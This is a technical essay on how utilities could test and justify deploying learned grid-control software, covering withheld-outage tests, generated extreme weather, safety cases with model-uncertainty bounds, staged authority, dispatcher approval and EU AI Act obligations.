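Double outages withheld for testing can easily leak into training. An overload might disconnect a second line, or the policy might open one itself, so the simulator has to end a training episode as soon as a second line in the same region goes out. Passing the test would also be evidence about the training method rather than the finished controller, because engineers would train the finished controller on every outage they had. They would have to argue that a method that generalizes from single outages to double ones can also generalize from double outages to triple ones.

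### Grid studies that come close

*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* reports the nearest equivalent to a forecast test for controllers. Its networks learned to imitate expert programs on a 14-bus grid, both intact and with one of six lines out. The training data did not include outages of two other lines. The plain network treats measurements as one long list, while the graph network uses the grid's connections.

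| Controller | Matches expert, familiar conditions | Matches expert, withheld outages | Days completed, withheld outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 77% | 35% | 84% |
| Graph network | 79% | 65% | 88% |
| Graph network trained on the withheld outages | Not reported | 81% | 93% |
| Doing nothing | Not applicable | Not applicable | 54% |
| Expert program that plans for any further line loss | Not applicable | Not applicable | 93% |

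The plain network agreed with the expert less than half as often under the withheld outages as under familiar ones, but it completed almost as many days (84% versus 86%). Several actions may be good enough in the same situation, so agreement with an expert is a poor measure of how well a policy runs the grid. The graph network completed 91% of days when a simulator checked each of its actions and cancelled those that would cause an overload. A withheld-disturbance test should therefore report results with and without such checks, because the checks can hide what the policy failed to learn.

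The withheld outages were apparently no harder than the familiar ones, since a do-nothing baseline completed 54% of days under the withheld outages and 47% under the familiar ones. So the result is evidence about new outages but not about more severe ones. The experiment also had no version with random removal and didn't compare removal everywhere with removal in one region.

Studies of emergency load shedding, which disconnects customers to restore voltage after a fault, test policies on faults at new locations more than on faults of new severity. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, trained a policy on faults at three buses and tested it on one new fault at a fourth. Hossain, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on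 faults at six buses of a 300-bus grid and tested at 33, including 27 new ones. Their average reward combines old and new locations, so readers could miss a poor result at the new ones.

Researchers have tested neural networks that predict power flows on more severe outages than those in the training data. *Optimization of computational budget for power system risk assessment* (2018) trained a network on grids with at most one line out and tested it on grids with two out. Sanghi and colleagues cite results from the benchmark *PFΔ* (2025), in which training on single outages improved predictions for double ones. In their own experiments, they trained networks on small grids and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. Training on three small grids together did about as well as training on the best one alone, and neither matched training on the 500-bus grid itself. Randomly varying the lines'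 electrical properties during training reduced the error by up to 54.6%, but adding random outages gave inconsistent results.

Other studies make the test conditions harder without retraining the policy. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose generator settings on a 118-bus grid. The cheapest policy overloaded lines in 36% of evaluations, and in 49% when every line's rating was cut to 85% of normal. For a policy with penalties for violations, the rate rose from 6% to 16%. But lower ratings make the problem harder for any controller, and without a policy trained on them for comparison, we can't tell how much of the increase comes from missing training data.

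### Generating extremes that have not happened

Meteorologists can also create extreme events to test against. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022, and looked for small changes that would make it resemble Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US coast in 2012. They used a weather model that combines physical equations with a learned correction. At each step they ran a two-day forecast, calculated how each starting value affected the pressure near Sandy's landfall point, and adjusted those values to lower the pressure there, with a penalty for large changes.

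After 1,000 steps, the altered storm turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything like it. The storm's severity depends partly on the penalty, which is arbitrary. Making the penalty five times as strong raised the pressure to about 940. Hakim and Agrawal also acknowledge that the method gives no probability for the storm and that their coarse model can't represent a hurricane's core.

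A method part-funded by the French grid operator RTE does estimate probabilities. *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 simulations of a physics-based climate model. A learned model repeatedly forecast which runs were heading towards a heat wave, and the program copied those and stopped others, keeping track of the probabilities as in multilevel splitting. The results agreed with those from 50,000 ordinary simulations, and the method was up to about 100 times as efficient as they were for the rarest heat waves. The learned model alone gave the wrong frequencies. The probabilities apply within the climate model, and the paper doesn't address how well they match the real world.

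Tsao and colleagues generate rainfall without physical equations, so they checked their model against real storms. They withheld the 96 most severe storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, then gave the model each storm's early rainfall and had it generate extreme continuations. For a typical storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. The model tends to make storms too long and too wet, so they treat its output as scenarios rather than extra years of record.

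An engineer could turn a generated heat wave into higher demand and lower line ratings, then test whether a controller can handle them. But a controller may also fail when the weather isn't extreme. The Iberian blackout began with high voltage on lightly loaded lines, so a search for the worst storm wouldn't have led to it. A search for the controller's own failures could use gradients to adjust demand or wind output, which vary smoothly, but not to choose which lines fail.

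*Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (Mai, Xiao and Weng, 2026) uses a generative model to propose severe combinations of line outages for the grid's current state, then tests them with AC power-flow calculations. With the same number of calculations, this method finds more severe cases than random sampling. A second network, trained only on the intact grid and single outages, helps choose the generative model's training examples, so the method might miss combinations that the second network wrongly classifies as harmless.

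No observation confirms that a generated case is realistic, so someone has to check it another way. Meteorologists can rerun the weather in an independent physics-based model, a test that Hakim and Agrawal recommend but have not yet done. For a grid case, the owners of power stations and data centres have to confirm how their equipment would respond, and grid engineers can then replay the case in a detailed dynamic simulation that was not used to generate it. If the same simulator is used to train the controller, generate the case and judge the result, a single error in it can affect all three.

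An unchecked generated case can still be useful if the controller fails it, because engineers can examine the failure and decide whether it could happen on the real grid. A pass is much less useful, because the generated case may have been easier than the real event.

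## Can partial evidence justify putting a controller into service?

Every method of checking a learned controller is incomplete, but a utility still has to decide whether to put the controller into service. Engineers disagree about whether several incomplete checks can together justify using it when no single check could.

The best argument for combining checks is that they miss different failures. A random search may miss a double outage that a proof covers. The proof may omit a data centre that disconnects itself, but a trial on the real grid would expose the controller to it. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to combine simulation, proof and operating experience. Utilities also lack complete evidence about human dispatchers, who were in charge before the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, and nobody has proved a bound on their error rate.

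Sceptics reply that different pieces of evidence often have the same gaps. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, all of the operators' calculations indicated that the grid could survive any single loss. Two calculations that use the same model will probably give the same result even if the model is wrong. A long list of passed tests could therefore reassure a regulator while providing little evidence that the controller is safe.

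Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different combinations of checks. A utility can tell which argument applies only by writing down what each check assumes.

### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. It consists of a claim, the reasoning for it, the evidence behind each step, and the remaining doubts.

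Suppose a utility wants a learned controller to relieve congestion (overloaded lines) in one region of its grid. The controller can open and close lines, and a runtime shield checks each action. The utility claims that the controller has less than a 1% chance of causing a blackout in the coming year, as long as demand stays below 105% of the record and lines fail one at a time. A 1% annual chance is equivalent to about one blackout in 100 years.

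The argument might start with the shield, which blocks any action that would leave the grid unable to survive the loss of another line. If the shield's software works, the controller can cause a blackout only if the shield's grid model is wrong, conditions go outside the stated range, or earlier actions have left no safe action. The utility needs evidence that each of these is unlikely.

One remaining doubt might be that nobody knows the voltage at which three local data centres disconnect. Recording it lets a reviewer find every step of the argument that depends on it. But a safety case can list only the doubts somebody thought of, and its writers usually work for the company that wants to use the controller, so it is worth paying a separate team to look for mistakes in the safety case.

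### Eight checks on one controller

The utility could put its congestion controller through every kind of check.

| Check | Claim it supports | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated weeks kept out of training | The controller handles ordinary weeks at least as well as current practice | The coming year resembles the archive, and the simulator responds as the grid would |
| Search for failures in a simulator | Failures are rarer than a stated rate | The simulator can produce the failures that matter, and the search reached them |
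| Certified bound on single decisions | No action overloads a line, for any load in the range | The line data and limits are right, and the verifier has no bugs |
| Proof about the grid and controller together | The grid stays within limits for a stated time after a disturbance | The equations include all the equipment that reacts, and the disturbance is within the stated range |
| Withheld-disturbance test | The training method copes with a kind of outage it never trained on | Real surprises are no more unfamiliar than the withheld outages |
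| Runtime shield | Dangerous actions don't reach the grid | The shield's model is right, and a safe action exists |
| Scores for the controller's flow predictions | The controller's model predicts the effects of actions accurately | Accuracy on the dispatchers' actions carries over to the controller's own choices |
| Operating record | Failures are rare in the conditions met so far | Future conditions are similar, and nobody has changed the controller |

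The first six in the table all depend on a grid model. If that model leaves out voltage, the controller could pass all six and still contribute to a blackout like the Iberian one. The last two compare the controller with measurements from the real grid, so only they could reveal a mistake in the model itself, but they have the least data about emergencies.

### How doubt about the model limits a proof

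A proof that failure is very unlikely is conditional on the model being right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much this matters for rare disasters. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

A risk report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. In one example, a report puts this probability at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and concludes that the upper bound on its risk depends mostly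 on the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

For the congestion controller, the same formula gives an upper limit:

P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the model is adequate) + P(model inadequate) × P(failure if it is inadequate).

Suppose the proofs and searches put the chance of a blackout in the coming year at 0.000001 if the model is adequate. Suppose also that the engineers think there is a 0.01 chance that the model is inadequate, and a 0.1 chance of a blackout in that case. The overall chance of a blackout is then at most 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 0.001.

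| Change to the evidence | Limit on the chance of a blackout in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001001 |
| A proof 1,000 times tighter | 0.001000001 |
| Half as much doubt about the model | 0.000501 |
| Ten years of operation without a failure | About 0.00035 |

Making the proof 1,000 times tighter lowers the limit by only 0.1%, while ten years without a blackout lower it by about 65%. An inadequate model with a 10% chance of a blackout each year would have only a 35% chance of lasting that long without one, so a clean record is evidence that the model is adequate. But if the danger arises only in a severe winter, ten mild years provide no such evidence.

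When a model's risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the model raises the overall probability, because almost any other value is higher. For risks in general, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.

The 0.01 is a judgement, and it may be too low. As a benchmark, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they point out that many flawed papers are never retracted. The evidence from grids is more worrying, since planners' models failed to reproduce the 1996 outage and didn't predict the data-centre disconnections.

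Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the doubt about the underlying theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. An engineer might put the doubt at 0.01% for the theory of AC power flow, which is very well established, 0.9% for the model, which has thousands of equipment settings, and 0.1% for the calculations. The total is about 1%, most of it from the model. The calculations still need checking, because software errors can stay hidden until conditions are extreme. Ord and colleagues cite a standard Java search routine whose bug appeared only with very large lists and went unnoticed for nine years.

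A safety case can succeed despite some doubt about the model. The utility's target is 0.01 a year, so a limit of 0.001 is well within it. The doubt could rise to nearly 10% before the limit exceeded the target. With a target as strict as the one for airliners, even a tiny doubt would be too much. Partial evidence can therefore be enough for a modest target, but only if the engineers can justify their estimates of how likely the model is to be wrong and what would happen if it were.

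### When two checks share an assumption

A second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose the utility also commissions a detailed dynamic simulation and thinks there is a 10% chance that this model is inadequate. If the two models go wrong independently, the chance that both are inadequate is 0.1%, and the limit on the chance of a blackout falls from 0.001 to about 0.0001.

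Now suppose that half of the doubt about the first model concerns generator protection settings that the dynamic simulation also uses. The chance that both models are inadequate is then about 0.55%, and the limit is 0.00055. The second model reduces the risk by less than half instead of by nine-tenths.

Shared assumptions can also make a controller and its shield fail together. In simulator tests, the controller might propose a dangerous action in one emergency in 1,000, and the shield might miss one dangerous action in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives one failure in a million emergencies. But suppose that in one real emergency in 10,000, the danger comes from excessive voltage, which neither the training simulator nor the shield's model includes. Both would fail in those emergencies, so the real failure rate would be about 100 times the calculated one.

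The learned weather models that Zhang and colleagues tested showed the same kind of dependence, and two grid simulators that use the same incorrect data from a utility would too.

Another proof about the same model would therefore help the utility less than a check that could fail for a different reason, such as testing protection relays on site or replaying recorded disturbances. Zhao and colleagues' approach is strongest when it combines such evidence with a proof. If the initial confidence and the later evidence both come from the same simulator, the sceptics are right that the later evidence adds little.

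### Giving the controller authority in stages

A utility can also start with uses where a mistake would do less harm. After shadow operation, it would let the controller advise dispatchers, then act within narrow limits, and then within wider ones.

Advice is the most familiar stage, and TenneT's switching tool already works this way, although it isn't learned. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes using machine learning to give operators real-time recommendations. At this stage, engineers can score the controller's predictions and learn why dispatchers reject its advice. The reasons may reveal a rule missing from the specification, such as never switching a substation while a crew is working there.

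The utility might give the congestion controller limited authority, such as three reversible switching actions a day in one region and none during storms. It would then see the results of actions the controller chose, including any tendency to choose actions whose effects the controller had underestimated. If the actions were independent, about 1,000 without a failure would put the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at roughly 0.3% per action. They would provide no direct evidence about storms, the most dangerous conditions, which the trial excludes for safety.

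Wider authority therefore exposes the controller to some conditions for the first time. The utility can reduce the risk by adding one condition at a time, for example by letting the controller act with one line out at moderate demand before letting it do so at high demand. The utility should also decide in advance what would end the trial and what the controller must face before the next condition is added. Otherwise, the controller could pass after a year in which it faced nothing difficult.

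Early stages need less evidence because less is at stake. If the chance of a blackout in a year is 0.001, a controller that could cut off only 50,000 customers would cut off an average of 50 a year, while one that could cut off five million would cut off an average of 5,000. But limiting where the controller may act doesn't always limit the damage, since an overload in one region can spread to others. The Xinchang pilot avoided most of this problem by staying on a local distribution grid.

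### Operator approval as a safeguard

Requiring a dispatcher to approve each action may be a weak safeguard against rare dangerous recommendations. Suppose the controller makes ten recommendations a day and one in 10,000 is dangerous. The control room would receive a dangerous one about every 2.7 years. If five dispatchers share the work equally, each would see one about every 14 years, after approving thousands of good ones.

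People who work with a reliable system can come to rely on it too much, a tendency called automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act names this bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to remain aware of it, especially when the system makes recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias because it focuses too much on AI providers. A dispatcher who knows about automation bias but has two minutes and a screen of unfamiliar switching actions may still have little choice but to trust the controller.

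Careful professionals also make mistakes, even when a life may depend on their work. Ord and colleagues cite studies which imply that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when they give a drug. This is only a rough guide to control rooms, because it doesn't measure how often people approve bad advice. But a utility that assumes dispatcher approval reduces risk a hundredfold is assuming that dispatchers catch 99% of dangerous recommendations, and it needs evidence for that.

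It could get some by inserting dangerous recommendations into training sessions and counting how many the dispatchers reject. The inserted cases would have to be rare. If half of the recommendations in a session were dangerous, dispatchers would be much more alert than on an ordinary shift.

Approval is most useful when the dispatcher has time to review the plan and has information that the model lacks. TenneT's operators have time because they see their plans the evening before. A dispatcher who has just had a call about an approaching storm might reject a plan that did well in every simulation. If the dispatcher judges the plan only by the line loadings that the controller's own model predicts, the approval rests on the same assumptions as the plan and is hardly an independent check.

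### What the rules require in late 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, water or heating, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page. Article 14 requires designs that let people monitor, override and stop the system. A "stop" button or similar procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. For a grid controller, that would have to mean handing control to a dispatcher or a backup controller.

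The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties for critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A controller already in service by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A utility that retrains its controller every year will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

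It is also unclear which grid controllers will count as safety components. The 2026 regulation covers components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Under its introductory text, a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for purposes such as automation or "performance optimisation". A company could therefore argue that its congestion controller has no safety function because it is intended only to cut redispatch costs. But the controller might still qualify under the second part of the definition, because its failure could cause a blackout.

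The examples in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) don't settle the matter. The draft classifies a system that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, which suggests that a controller that switches power lines would be too. Among advisory tools, anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but a system that warns a control centre of an impending outage is not. Another example treats anomaly detection as low enough in risk to be exempt when a human operator checks the results. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, reports that under the draft, human involvement doesn't by itself rule out high-risk status. The Commission published the draft in May, before the July regulation changed the definition.

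The Act does not set a numerical standard of proof for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, which providers must declare in the instructions for use. The article suggests backup or fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the acknowledged state of the art. Neither text specifies whether one blackout in 100 years is acceptable, or how confident a utility must be of meeting that target.

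Government guidance on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment, is also qualitative. In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies, together representing seven countries including the US, Australia, Germany and the UK, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They warn that models of industrial processes can drift over time and that AI can lead to safety procedures being bypassed. According to a summary by Cyber Compliance Watch, the four principles are to understand the risks of AI, choose its uses carefully, set up governance with continuous testing, and build in safety practices such as human oversight. A safety case could show how a utility follows each principle, but the utility would still have to choose and defend its own limit on the chance of a blackout.
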